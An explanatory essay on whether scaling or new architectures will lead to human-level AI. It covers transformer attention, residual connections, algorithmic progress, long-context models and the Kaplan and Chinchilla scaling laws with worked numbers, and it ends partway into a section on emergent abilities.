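# Will scaling and new architectures produce human-level AI? The evidence from ten cases

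## What the question asks, and the terms it is argued in

Human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), means a system that does nearly all intellectual work about as well as a capable person. Several companies are trying to build one, and much of their progress so far has come from scaling neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules. Scaling means using more parameters, data or computation without changing the basic method. Researchers disagree about whether scaling alone will produce human-level AI, whether changes to the architecture (the way a network's parts fit together) will also be needed, or whether progress will level off first. They disagree partly about the facts and partly because they use "human-level" and "plateau" to mean different things.

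### Networks, tokens and training

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations carried out by units. Each unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and applies a fixed function to the sum, for example one that turns every negative number into zero. The weights are the network's parameters. A layer is a set of units that work side by side on the same inputs, and its outputs become the inputs of the next layer. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article from the AI news site Transformer, traces the idea to the perceptron, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt designed in the late 1950s. By the 1970s most of the field preferred hand-written rules. One project asked doctors how they recognised bacterial infections and turned the answers into hundreds of if-then statements, which left out whatever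 the doctors could not put into words. Today's large language models have hundreds of billions of parameters, none of which people set by hand.

A language model is a neural network that works on text. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a list of numbers. Nearly all current models then pass these numbers through a transformer, an architecture that Google researchers introduced in 2017. The last layer gives a probability for every token that could come next. To produce a sentence, the software picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

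The parameters get most of their values in pretraining. The model receives a very large corpus and has to predict each token from the ones before it. Its score is the loss, or log-perplexity, which is the average negative log-probability it gave to the true next token. Over N tokens:

L = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token i | all earlier tokens)

A model that always gave the true token a probability of one in four would have a loss of 1.39 (the natural logarithm of 4). At one in two, the loss would be 0.69. A loss of zero would require perfect certainty, which is impossible with ordinary text because most sentences can continue in more than one way. After each batch of text, an algorithm called gradient descent works out whether slightly raising or lowering each parameter would have reduced the loss, and moves the parameter a little in that direction. The result is a base model, and the number of arithmetic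 operations (FLOP) used in training is the training compute.

A base model continues text, so developers train it further to answer questions. They use examples of good answers, people's ratings of its output, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the procedure strengthens whatever led to success. Reinforcement learning produces reasoning models, which write a long series of intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. After training, the developer usually freezes the parameters and puts the model to use. Running the finished model is called inference. Inference uses more computation the longer the model writes, but it doesn't change the parameters. "More compute" can therefore mean a bigger training run or a longer answer from the same model, and the evidence about the two is different.

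### What counts as human-level

Some definitions of human-level AI are based on the tasks a system can perform. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models drafted and people checked, define AGI mainly as systems that perform most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of domains. They contrast this with "high-level machine intelligence", the term in a large survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, which requires machines to outperform people at every task. A system that did all the world's office work but could not fit a kitchen might meet the first definition but would fail the second. In the 2023 round of that survey, the median date was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for "full automation of labor", although the two terms sound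 nearly the same. Even with a single definition, framing the question differently could move the answers by ten to fifteen years. Definitions do not explain all the disagreement, because Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training who look at the same data in the same organisation still reach very different conclusions.

Other definitions are based on how much experience a system needs before it can do something new. François Chollet, who designed the ARC-AGI tests, defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. The Transformer article compares its writer's driving practice with that of Waymo's driving system. Florida required her to drive for 50 supervised hours before she could get a licence, which is about 1,500 miles at an average of 30 miles an hour. Waymo's system has driven more than 200 million miles on real roads, over a hundred thousand times as far, and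 billions more in simulation. The comparison is a little unfair to the system, because a teenager has already spent sixteen years seeing and moving before her first lesson, but that head start is unlikely to account for such a large gap.

A system could meet one family of definitions and fail the other. Suppose a company trained a model to do most office jobs, using millions of practice attempts for each. The model would meet the economic definition but be a very poor learner. A robot that learned as fast as a four-year-old, and knew only as much as one, would be a good learner but fail the economic definition. Real systems are already uneven in a related way. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Stanford audience in 2026 that language models had passed human intelligence in some areas, and pointed to an OpenAI model that had disproved a mathematical conjecture. He also said,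 according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman says a whole generation of researchers held AI back*, that on very long tasks that call for judgement they "seem much worse than people."

### Four things people call a plateau

"Plateau" is looser still. It can mean any of the following.

- The loss stops falling. For example, a company trains a new base model with ten times the compute of the old one, and it predicts unseen text no better.
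- The gains per unit of compute shrink. For example, the loss still falls, but a step that used to cost $10 million now costs $100 million.
- The inputs stop growing. For example, developers have already used nearly all the good text on the internet, so the next corpus is hardly larger than the last.
- A particular ability stays missing. For example, every new model writes better code than the one before it, and none of them remembers next month what a user taught it today.

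A model's loss can keep falling even as each further reduction takes more compute. Suppose that every tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by a tenth. The loss then goes from 2.00 to 1.80, 1.62 and 1.46 and never stops falling, but each step takes ten times as much compute as the one before and brings a slightly smaller drop. Such a trend predicts shrinking gains per unit of compute, so shrinking gains alone cannot show that it has broken. Nor do they settle how useful the next model will be, because nobody has a reliable formula for turning loss into ability. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, describes a range of possibilities. If abilities rise only by a fixed amount each time effective compute (hardware and better algorithms taken together) multiplies by a given factor, progress will be slow. If abilities grow in proportion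 to effective compute, they will grow exponentially. The paper leaves open which of these will hold.

People arguing in public about AI regularly use evidence for one kind of plateau as evidence for another. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree*, from the spring of 2025, is an example. It quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who said that the gains from scaling since GPT-4 had been "incremental and expensive", which is a claim about returns. It then cites projections that human-written data will run out by the end of the decade, which is a claim about inputs. It also gives Russell's view that current networks are large circuits with built-in limits on how they can represent concepts, which is a claim about a missing ability. None of these claims implies the others. For example, a shortage of text would hold back even a flawless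 architecture. The article also reports, as a sign of trouble, some respondents' complaint that GPT-5 had never appeared, but OpenAI released a model of that name later that year.

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, has made separate claims of two of these kinds. The first was about inputs. At a conference in 2024, he said that pretraining as the field knew it would end because "we have but one internet", a remark Philipp Dubach quotes in *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*. A year later, he said that present methods would keep bringing improvements but that something important would still be missing, as The Decoder (2025) reported. A falling loss or a record benchmark score would not count against this second view, because it allows for continued improvement.

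### Three positions

The most confident answer is that present methods will produce human-level AI if they are scaled up enough. This view is usually traced to *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton (2019) argued that across seventy years of AI research, "general methods that leverage computation" had won by a large margin because the price of computation kept falling. In his cases, researchers built their own understanding of a problem into a program, which helped at first but later held it back, and a cruder approach with far more computation overtook it. Chess programs that relied on massive search beat the world champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people play. Twenty years later, programs that combined search with learning by self-play had similar success at Go. In speech recognition, statistical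 methods beat programs that used detailed knowledge of phonemes and the vocal tract, and in computer vision, researchers abandoned hand-designed features.

Sutton's essay supports somewhat less than people now claim it does. It does not mention language models. Sutton thinks two methods can grow without limit, search and learning in general, and he wants systems that can discover as people do instead of containing what people have discovered. Critics of training on human text can quote that line as easily as its defenders can. The winning method also changes in his own history of speech recognition, where statistical models replaced hand-built programs and deep learning then replaced much of the statistics. A reader can accept every case in the essay and still expect another change of method before AI reaches human level.

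Altman is the best-known believer in scale. The Stanford Daily's *Sam Altman projects AGI development, AI integration at TreeHacks* (2026) reports that he told second-year students at TreeHacks, a Stanford hackathon, in February 2026 that they would graduate into a world with AGI. He also recalled that OpenAI's early plan was to push deep learning as far as it would go. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in March 2026 that his company did not see progress hitting a wall. Dubach thinks he meant progress from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning at inference, not from ever larger pretraining runs. If so, the "present methods" that optimists trust have changed since 2020.

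A more moderate version of that position is that scale will produce human-level AI together with further changes of the kind the field has already seen. The record gives this some support. Genewein and colleagues report that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance has fallen by about a factor of three a year over the past decade, mostly because many small improvements added up, with only a few breakthroughs as large as the transformer. People who hold this view expect more small improvements and perhaps another large one.

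In early 2026 Altman told students he would bet that there is another architecture to find, as big a gain as transformers were over LSTMs, the networks that many language systems used before 2017. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, took this as a concession and contrasted it with Altman's claim fourteen months earlier that OpenAI knew how to build AGI. That reading is doubtful. According to a reader's comment on Marcus's post, Altman was answering a question about which part of AI today is as undervalued as OpenAI was in 2016, and he added that models are now clever enough to help with the search. He could suggest where to look for a breakthrough without conceding that AGI needs one. He was apparently speaking at TreeHacks, where he also promised AGI within a few years. Later in 2026, The Decoder reported, he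 called betting against the scaling of language models "quite misguided".

Others think that the field needs a different paradigm. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the news agency AFP in early 2025 that "just scaling up LLMs" would not lead to human-level AI (Fortune, 2025). In his own research programme, models predict abstract states of the world instead of words. Russell's objection to circuits also supports this view. Sutskever is harder to place. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025, he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and said that the field was now back in an age of research, "just with big computers". He thinks models must learn far more efficiently, as people do, and says he has ideas about how. He will not discuss them in public, so nobody outside his company can tell whether he is looking for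 one more component or a new foundation. The sceptics' case is weakened by having to rest mostly on principle. The Transformer article, though sympathetic to them, concedes that there is little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon.

### The AAAI survey of 2025

Sceptics often cite a survey published in March 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. The AAAI asked its community how likely "scaling up" current AI approaches was to yield AGI, and 76% answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely". The AI Now Institute's *2025 Landscape Report* (2025) and Frank Landymore, in *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions*, both report the question in roughly those words. Live Science narrowed it to large language models, which changes what the answer means, because "current AI approaches" also includes reinforcement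 learning and everything else in use at the time.

The figure also combines two of the three positions. Someone who expects success from scale plus one more invention like the transformer could tick "unlikely", and so could someone who thinks neural networks are a mistake. Answers to another question suggest that the second group was not small. In its chapter on reasoning, AAAI (2025) reports that 61.8% of respondents thought at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning must be symbolic (based on explicit rules and logic), a view that few people at the companies that train the largest models would share.

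The survey had 475 participants. About 20% were students, 67% gave a university as their main affiliation, 19% gave a corporate research environment, and 53% were in North America. Participants also chose which themes to answer. The questions on reasoning were answered by 55%, those on robots and other embodied systems by 31%, and those on the theme of another chapter, *AI Perception vs. Reality*, by 36%. Each of these themes therefore had roughly 150 to 260 respondents, so the 76% is probably a share of a group about that size, although press reports imply that it is a share of all 475. AAAI warns of self-selection in its chapter on embodied AI. The people with the closest view of the newest models were a minority of the sample, though their employers also need scaling to succeed.

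The answers date from early 2025 at the latest, about half a year after OpenAI showed its first reasoning model. Grace and colleagues published their survey in a journal in October 2025, but its answers are from 2023. The figures that forecasters take from it are estimates of when human-level AI will arrive, not of whether scaling will produce it.

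## The transformer: direct links between distant parts of a text

Altman told students to expect another architecture as big as the transformer, which brought the largest measured gain from a new architecture in language modelling. The transformer differs from the LSTM in how information gets from one part of a text to another. In an LSTM, information from a word on the first page can reach the tenth page only by passing through every word in between, whereas a transformer connects the two in a single step.

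### Why recurrent networks lose the start of a text

An LSTM is a recurrent network, which reads tokens in order. It keeps a state, a fixed-length list of numbers, and at each token it computes a new state from the old state and the token. The state holds all the information the network retains about the text so far, so information about token 1 has to survive 1,000 updates to reach token 1,001.

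If each update preserves 99% of a signal, 37% remains after 100 steps and about 0.004% after 1,000. If each update instead amplifies the signal by 1%, it grows about 21,000-fold over 1,000 steps and overwhelms everything else. Training has the same weakness, because to trace a mistake at token 1,001 back to what the network did at token 1, gradient descent multiplies together the effects of all the steps between. When that product is close to zero, the network gets almost no correction for having dropped the information, so it does not learn to keep it.

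The LSTM (long short-term memory) eases this problem with gates, learned switches that control how much of the old state to keep. A gate that keeps 99.9% at each step leaves 37% of the original state after 1,000 steps. But the state has a fixed size, so storing new information can displace old information. The network also cannot begin one step until it has finished the last, so it makes poor use of chips that can do thousands of operations at once.

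### Attention, with a worked example

Researchers had already added attention to recurrent networks. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, removed the recurrent part and kept the attention. In their design, the layer multiplies each token's list of numbers (its vector) by three learned matrices to get three new vectors. The query encodes what would be useful at this position, the key encodes what the token has to match against, and the value is the content it passes on. The layer compares one token's query with the key of every token it is allowed to see, and the better the match, the more of that token's value goes into the result:

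Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, and d is the number of entries in each query. Dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing so large that training stalls. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results, so the weights are positive and add up to one.

This example uses three tokens, "Maria", "slept" and "she", and invented vectors of two numbers each. The layer computes a new vector for "she", whose query is (2, 0).

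| Token | Key | Query × key | Divided by √2 | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | (2, 1) | 4 | 2.83 | 0.768 | (10, 0) |
| slept | (0, 2) | 0 | 0 | 0.045 | (0, 10) |
| she | (1, 0) | 2 | 1.41 | 0.187 | (2, 2) |

The result is 0.768 × (10, 0) + 0.045 × (0, 10) + 0.187 × (2, 2), or about (8.1, 0.8). Most of it comes from "Maria", so the vector for "she" now includes information about who "she" refers to.

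Distance itself doesn't reduce a token's weight in this calculation, but additional tokens do. If 1,000 irrelevant tokens with a score of zero stood between "Maria" and "she", the weight on "Maria" would fall from 77% to under 2%. A model can compensate by learning to give relevant tokens higher scores. If "Maria" scored 10 instead of 2.83, it would get about 96% of the weight even with the 1,000 extra tokens. A recurrent network has no comparable way to recover the name once its state has lost it.

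A transformer layer runs several attention operations in parallel (eight in the original), because a single weighted average would blur different kinds of information together. It then passes each token's vector through a small ordinary neural network. The model also adds a position signal to each token, since attention alone ignores word order. In language models, a mask hides later tokens, so the model has to predict each token from the ones before it.

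### One step instead of n, and what it costs

Vaswani's team compared the longest path that a signal must travel between two positions in a text of n tokens. It is n steps in a recurrent layer and one in an attention layer. An attention layer can also process all positions at the same time. However, it compares every token with every other, so its computation grows with n² × d, where d is now the length of a token's vector. The computation in a recurrent layer grows with n × d². Attention therefore needs less computation whenever the text has fewer tokens than the vector has numbers. With the original model's vectors of 512 numbers, these formulas imply that attention needs about a tenth of the computation of a recurrent layer on a 50-token sentence, but almost 200 times as much on 100,000 tokens.

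The larger of the two transformers in the paper scored 28.4 on English-to-German translation, measured by BLEU, which compares a translation's overlap with human translations. The best earlier result was 26.4, from a group of models that together used over three times as much training compute. Vaswani and colleagues trained the larger transformer in three and a half days on eight chips. But the training examples were single sentences, so parallel training contributed more to the result than links across long distances did.

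Better evidence about distance came in 2020, when Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI compared the loss of LSTMs and transformers at each position in a longer passage. A model should predict the next token better when it has more preceding text to use. The two architectures did about equally well early in the passage, but the LSTMs stopped gaining from extra context within about 100 tokens, while the transformers kept gaining. This was a missing-ability plateau. More compute could still lower an LSTM's overall loss, but the LSTMs did not learn to use text from a few paragraphs earlier. Switching to transformers removed that limit. None of the other cases shows an architecture ending a plateau so clearly.

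### The same problem across layers

Signals also have to travel up through a network's layers, and before 2015 deep networks had trouble with this too. Kaiming He and colleagues, then at Microsoft, showed the problem in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015). A plain image-recognition network with 56 layers trained worse than one with 20. In another comparison, a plain 34-layer network had a higher error than an 18-layer one, even on the training images. That is odd, because the deeper network could have matched the shallower one by having its extra layers copy their input, a solution that training did not find.

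Their remedy was to make copying the default. A residual layer computes a change, F(x), and adds it to its input, giving x + F(x). If the layer has nothing useful to add, F(x) can be close to zero and x passes through almost unchanged. Across many layers, the output is the original x plus the sum of all the changes, so there is always a path along which nothing multiplies the signal. With these connections, the 34-layer network beat the 18-layer one by 2.8 percentage points. Kaiming He's team doubted that vanishing signals explained the failure of their plain networks, because another technique already kept signals from vanishing. They guessed that very deep plain networks learn extremely slowly. The residual connection helped whatever the cause, and the transformer uses one around every attention operation.

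The sum x + F(x) then stayed almost unchanged for a decade. In hyper-connections, proposed in 2024, the network carries several parallel versions of x and mixes them at each layer with a learned matrix. The mixing lowers the loss, but it brings back the multiplication. A gain of 1.1 per layer, for example, becomes about 300 after sixty layers. Xie, Wei and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek measured gains of up to 3,000 in a model with 27 billion parameters (*mHC*, 2025), and its loss suddenly jumped about 12,000 steps into training.

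Their fix, manifold-constrained hyper-connections, requires every entry of the mixing matrix to be zero or positive, and every row and column to add up to one. The matrix can then move a signal between streams but cannot increase the total. The product of such matrices has the same properties, so the guarantee holds at any depth. The training software approximates these sums by rescaling rows and columns in turn, twenty times, and the largest gain fell to about 1.6. The gain isn't exactly 1 because no fixed number of rounds makes the sums exact, as *Spectral-Sphere-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) points out in proposing a different constraint.

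The constrained model finished with a loss 0.021 below that of an ordinary residual network. It scored 51.0 against 43.8 on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, and 63.4 against 59.0 on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. Training took 6.7% longer. DeepSeek ran these tests on its own design, and the advantage shrank a little between 3 billion and 27 billion parameters. DeepSeek was confident enough in the design to use it in a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The design is a useful refinement, but a much smaller advance than the move from LSTMs to transformers.

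### How much of the progress came from architecture

By one well-known estimate, better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the sources of this gain. They first took a small modern transformer, replaced its newer components one at a time with older ones, such as an earlier activation function or optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most replacements raised the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped, since multiplying all the separate gains, including the one from replacing the LSTM with the transformer, predicted a factor of 21.7, but the combined improvement was only 7.9.

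They then trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes, up to 20.5 million parameters for the LSTMs and 29 million for the transformers, and compared how the loss fell as compute rose. The transformer's lead grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. But an early-style transformer and a modern one improved at nearly the same rate, so the refinements made after 2017 gave about the same advantage at every size tested.

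Gundlach and colleagues extend these lines to the training budgets of 2023 and account for a total gain of 3,360-fold. The move from LSTMs to transformers contributes a factor of 352, a better balance between parameters and data (based on the scaling laws discussed next) contributes 3.7, and everything else contributes about 2.6. Because these factors multiply, their shares have to be calculated on a logarithmic scale, where the change of architecture accounts for 72% of the gain. This fits badly with the account by Genewein and colleagues, in which many small improvements produced most of the gain. It also quantifies Altman's comparison, since an invention equal to the transformer would have to contribute a factor of several hundred at the largest scales.

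The factor of 352 is an extrapolation over several powers of ten, so small changes in the slopes change it a lot. An earlier version of the same paper put the total at 6,930, about twice the current total. The LSTM was a plain one-layer model, and Gundlach's team acknowledge that more thorough tuning might have made it scale better. Their measurements at least support the direction of the result, because the transformer's lead grew within the range they trained.

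Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) show in *Small-Scale Experiments* how much tuning can matter at these sizes. They trained transformers of 4 to 34 million parameters with different hyperparameters, settings such as the learning rate that are chosen before training. When they tried four combinations at each size, they saw no regular relation between size and loss. A relation appeared with 64 combinations but was accurate only with 256. Larger models were easier to tune. About 8% of combinations came close to the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28% at 134 million. A small-scale comparison without careful tuning can therefore reflect which design was tuned better. Lourie and colleagues warn that even with good tuning, small errors build up when researchers extend a curve to much larger models.

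A lab might also drop an important invention after a small test, because a new architecture whose advantage grows with compute may look ordinary at that scale. At the lowest level of performance, the transformer would have looked like a moderate improvement.

Gundlach's team held the data fixed, but in September 2026 two other researchers published an experiment that varied both data and model design. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took an open training recipe, starting with GPT-2's, and a public text collection. They trained models on combinations of the two and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOP, six years of better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and six years of better model recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent. The newer collections came from wider scrapes of the web and had better filtering, for example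 by a classifier that predicts which pages will improve a model.

These results are consistent with the factor of 352. Every recipe in the experiment was already a transformer, so the experiment did not measure the switch to the transformer, which was the architectural change that mattered most. Its figure of 3.7 agrees well with the modest gains that Gundlach's team found for refinements after 2017. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* similarly concludes that much of what people call algorithmic progress may be better data plus a handful of changes whose benefits grow with scale.

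The factor of 12 for data may not carry over to the largest models. Small models have little capacity, so each poor document does more harm, and the benchmarks mostly tested the kind of English prose that the newer collections favour. The experiment also didn't measure how architecture makes large training runs possible. A design that stops a run from breaking down at 10^25 FLOP saves nothing at 10^19, where runs are stable without it. Much of the work on architecture since 2019 has been of this kind, including DeepSeek's constraint on hyper-connections. Architecture's share of progress has no single value, because the transformer's contribution depended on companies being willing to pay for ever larger runs.

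### Cheaper alternatives to full attention

The n² growth in computation wasn't a problem for sentences, but it is one for models that read whole code repositories or write long chains of thought. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, calls attention "prohibitively slow" on very long sequences. A transformer also needs more memory with every token it writes, because it stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in the KV cache.

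State-space models return to a fixed-size state. In simplified form, they update it by

h(t) = A × h(t−1) + B × x(t)

where x(t) is the current token's vector, h(t) is the state, and A and B are matrices. There is no nonlinear function between one state and the next, unlike in an LSTM, so the hardware can combine many updates at once during training. The cost grows with n instead of n², and the memory needed to write the next token stays the same however long the text is. This solves the LSTM's problem with parallel training, and careful choices of A make signals last longer. Improvements made for transformers can carry over too. *mHC-SSM* (2026), for instance, applies DeepSeek's constrained mixing to state-space language models.

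The fixed size of the state is still a limit, and Samy Jelassi and colleagues proved a version of this limit in 2024. Suppose a model must read a random string and then repeat it. A state of b bits can take at most 2^b values. If there are more possible strings than that, at least two must leave the model in the same state, and it will give the same answer for both. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a random string of 1,000 tokens contains about 15,600 bits, so no model with a smaller state can copy every such string, however it is trained. A transformer can search the original string for the last few tokens it wrote and copy the token that follows them. In their experiments, transformers also learned to copy more efficiently than state-space models and did better on longer strings.

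The theorem is less of a problem in practice, because ordinary text is far more predictable than random strings and the state of a large model can hold much more than 15,600 bits. But people also ask models to reproduce nearly random details, such as a serial number or a variable name from earlier in a file, and a state that summarises the text may have dropped them. As a compromise, hybrid models use mostly recurrent layers, which need less computation, and keep some attention layers for exact lookup. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, from 2025, has one attention layer for every three recurrent ones.

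Sparse attention keeps the lookup but does fewer comparisons. *DeepSeek-V4* alternates between two methods. In some layers, the model compresses the keys and values of each small group of tokens into one entry, uses a scoring step that takes little compute to pick the entries most relevant to the current token, and attends only to those. In the other layers, it compresses much larger groups and attends to all the resulting entries. At a compression of 100 to 1, for example, a million tokens would become 10,000 entries. Both kinds of layer also keep the most recent tokens uncompressed, since these usually matter most for predicting the next token.

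DeepSeek estimates that, with a million tokens of context, the larger V4 model needs 27% of the compute per new token and 10% of the cache that its predecessor, V3.2, needed, even though V3.2 already used sparse attention. The cache is about 2% of the size required by a common form of full attention. Two distant tokens are still one step apart, but that step now often leads to a summary of a passage instead of the passage itself. Only tests can show whether this loses anything important.

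### How well models use a million tokens

DeepSeek ran two such tests at a length of one million tokens. MRCR measures whether a model can retrieve a particular item from its context, and CorpusQA, which is closer to real use, measures whether it can answer questions about a large body of documents.

| Model | MRCR | CorpusQA |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.9 | 71.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, longest reasoning | 83.5 | 62.0 |
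| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.3 | 53.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, no reasoning | 44.7 | 35.6 |

An LSTM that stopped benefiting from more context after 100 tokens would fail both tests. But a model with a context window of a million tokens may still not use all of them equally well. On MRCR, V4's retrieval stayed steady up to about 128,000 tokens and then declined. All three models also scored about 20 points lower on CorpusQA than on MRCR. This weakly suggests that finding a passage is easier than answering questions from a whole collection, though the two scores measure different things. DeepSeek chose the tests and ran them on its own and its rivals' models, but left out OpenAI's GPT-5.4 because too many requests to it failed.

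The table also shows that V4-Pro's MRCR score nearly doubles when it writes out a chain of thought first, even though its architecture is the same in both rows. A moderate amount of reasoning was enough to bring the score to 83.3, and the longest setting added almost nothing. On CorpusQA, moving from the moderate setting to the longest raised the score from 56.5 to 62.0. Some errors that look like failures of attention over long distances therefore happen because the model takes too few reasoning steps with the information attention has found.

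## Scaling laws from GPT-3 to GPT-4.5 and the 2024 claim of a slowdown

The transformer's advantage grew with compute, which gave companies a reason to build larger ones. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured what the extra compute would buy. Working mainly at OpenAI, they trained transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens. The loss followed a power law in parameters, in data and in compute, provided the other quantities were not in short supply. In a power law, multiplying the input by some factor always multiplies the output by another fixed factor. For compute the relation was

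L = (C₀ / C)^0.050

where C is the training compute, spent on a model of the best size, and C₀ is a constant that depends on the text and on how the software cuts it into tokens. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 0.89. Halving the loss takes about a million times the compute.

The network's shape mattered much less than its size. A wide model with 6 layers had a loss within 3% of that of a narrower model with 48. The result covers only transformers of different shapes.

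Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to use most additional compute to train larger models. For ten times the compute, they recommended making the model about five times larger and using about twice as much data. Loss fell slightly faster with data than with parameters, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a larger model needs fewer tokens to reach a given loss, so enlarging the model was the better choice when compute was the only limit. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens.

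The same paper gives an early estimate of where the trend would end. Two of its laws contradict each other if extended far enough, because the recommended training runs add data too slowly to reach the loss that the compute law predicts. Their predictions cross at roughly 9 × 10^23 FLOP, within a factor of ten either way. Kaplan's team expected the trend to break at or before that point, and suggested that a model trained with that much compute might have learned everything predictable about text. GPT-4 later used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, by Epoch AI's estimate. By then developers had dropped the paper's advice about parameters, and the calculation depended on that advice.

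### The Chinchilla formula, with numbers

They dropped it because of an experiment at DeepMind. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 transformers, the largest with 16 billion parameters, and found that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion. They trace part of their disagreement with Kaplan's team to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually lower the rate during a run, and the loss improves as they do. Kaplan's team planned every run for the same length, so when they measured the loss partway through a run, the rate had not yet dropped. This made training on less data look worse than it was and skewed their advice. Most of their models were also much smaller than DeepMind's.

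Hoffmann's team tested their advice by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU and Gopher 60.0%, so Gopher's score had understated what that amount of compute could achieve. A group of forecasters had expected the best model of June 2023, over a year later, to reach 63.4%.

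The formula they fitted to their runs is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the loss at the end of pretraining, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens.
- E is the floor, the loss that even a perfect predictor would have.
- A/N^α is the penalty for having a limited number of parameters. A sets its size, and α sets how quickly it shrinks as N grows.
- B/D^β is the penalty for training on a limited amount of data, with B and β in the same roles.

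The published fit predicts a model's loss as E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For Chinchilla, the parameter term is 0.083 and the data term is 0.163, so the predicted loss is about 1.94. Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so using ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens takes a hundred times the compute. This lowers the predicted loss to about 1.81 and roughly halves the reducible part, which is the loss above E, from 0.25 to 0.12.

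These constants were slightly wrong. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 data points from the positions and colours of the dots in one of DeepMind's figures. Refitting the formula to these points gave E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658.

| | Original constants | Corrected constants |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | 1.690 | 1.817 |
| Penalty for limited parameters | 0.083 | 0.081 |
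| Penalty for limited data | 0.163 | 0.075 |
| Chinchilla's predicted loss | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| With 100 times the compute | 1.81 | 1.89 |

DeepMind's fitting software stopped too early because the team had averaged the errors over the data points instead of adding them up, which the team later confirmed. The published formula also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data penalty by about 13% for a typical run. Besiroglu and colleagues noticed, too, that the original margins of error were so narrow that they would have required some 600,000 training runs. The main advice survived and became more consistent, because the corrected formula gives about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio DeepMind had used for Chinchilla, while the original constants implied about 70.

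The correction also shows that the floor is poorly known. It moved by 0.13, about as much as the original formula predicts loss would fall with a hundredfold increase in compute. The form of the equation is open to dispute too. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a different equation, and its error was about a third of the Chinchilla formula's when predicting larger models on one dataset. In the most distant extrapolations on that dataset, its error was almost as large as the Chinchilla formula's.

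### Why both sides cite the curve

An optimist can point out that, under the formula, more compute always lowers the loss, and every hundredfold increase halves the gap between the loss and the lowest value it can reach. Kaplan's team thought that this gap might be the more meaningful measure, and that even a small decrease in it could significantly improve quality.

A sceptic can read the same numbers as a 6% fall in loss for a hundred times the money. Halving the reducible part of the loss again takes another hundredfold increase, and three halvings take a millionfold increase. The trend has predicted these shrinking gains from the beginning.

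If we convert the loss to probabilities using the original constants, the typical probability that the model gives to the true next token (its geometric mean) rises from 14.4% to 16.3%. That gain is small for a single token, but the probabilities of successive tokens multiply, so over a passage of 100 tokens the better model gives the true text about 200,000 times as much probability. These figures don't settle whether the improvement is worth the cost, which depends on what the better model can do.

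### Loss and ability: the dispute over emergence

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) collected tasks on which small models did no better than chance and large ones did much better. It called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. For example, the scores of GPT-3 versions on simple arithmetic, such as adding three-digit numbers, stayed close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, then rose sharply.

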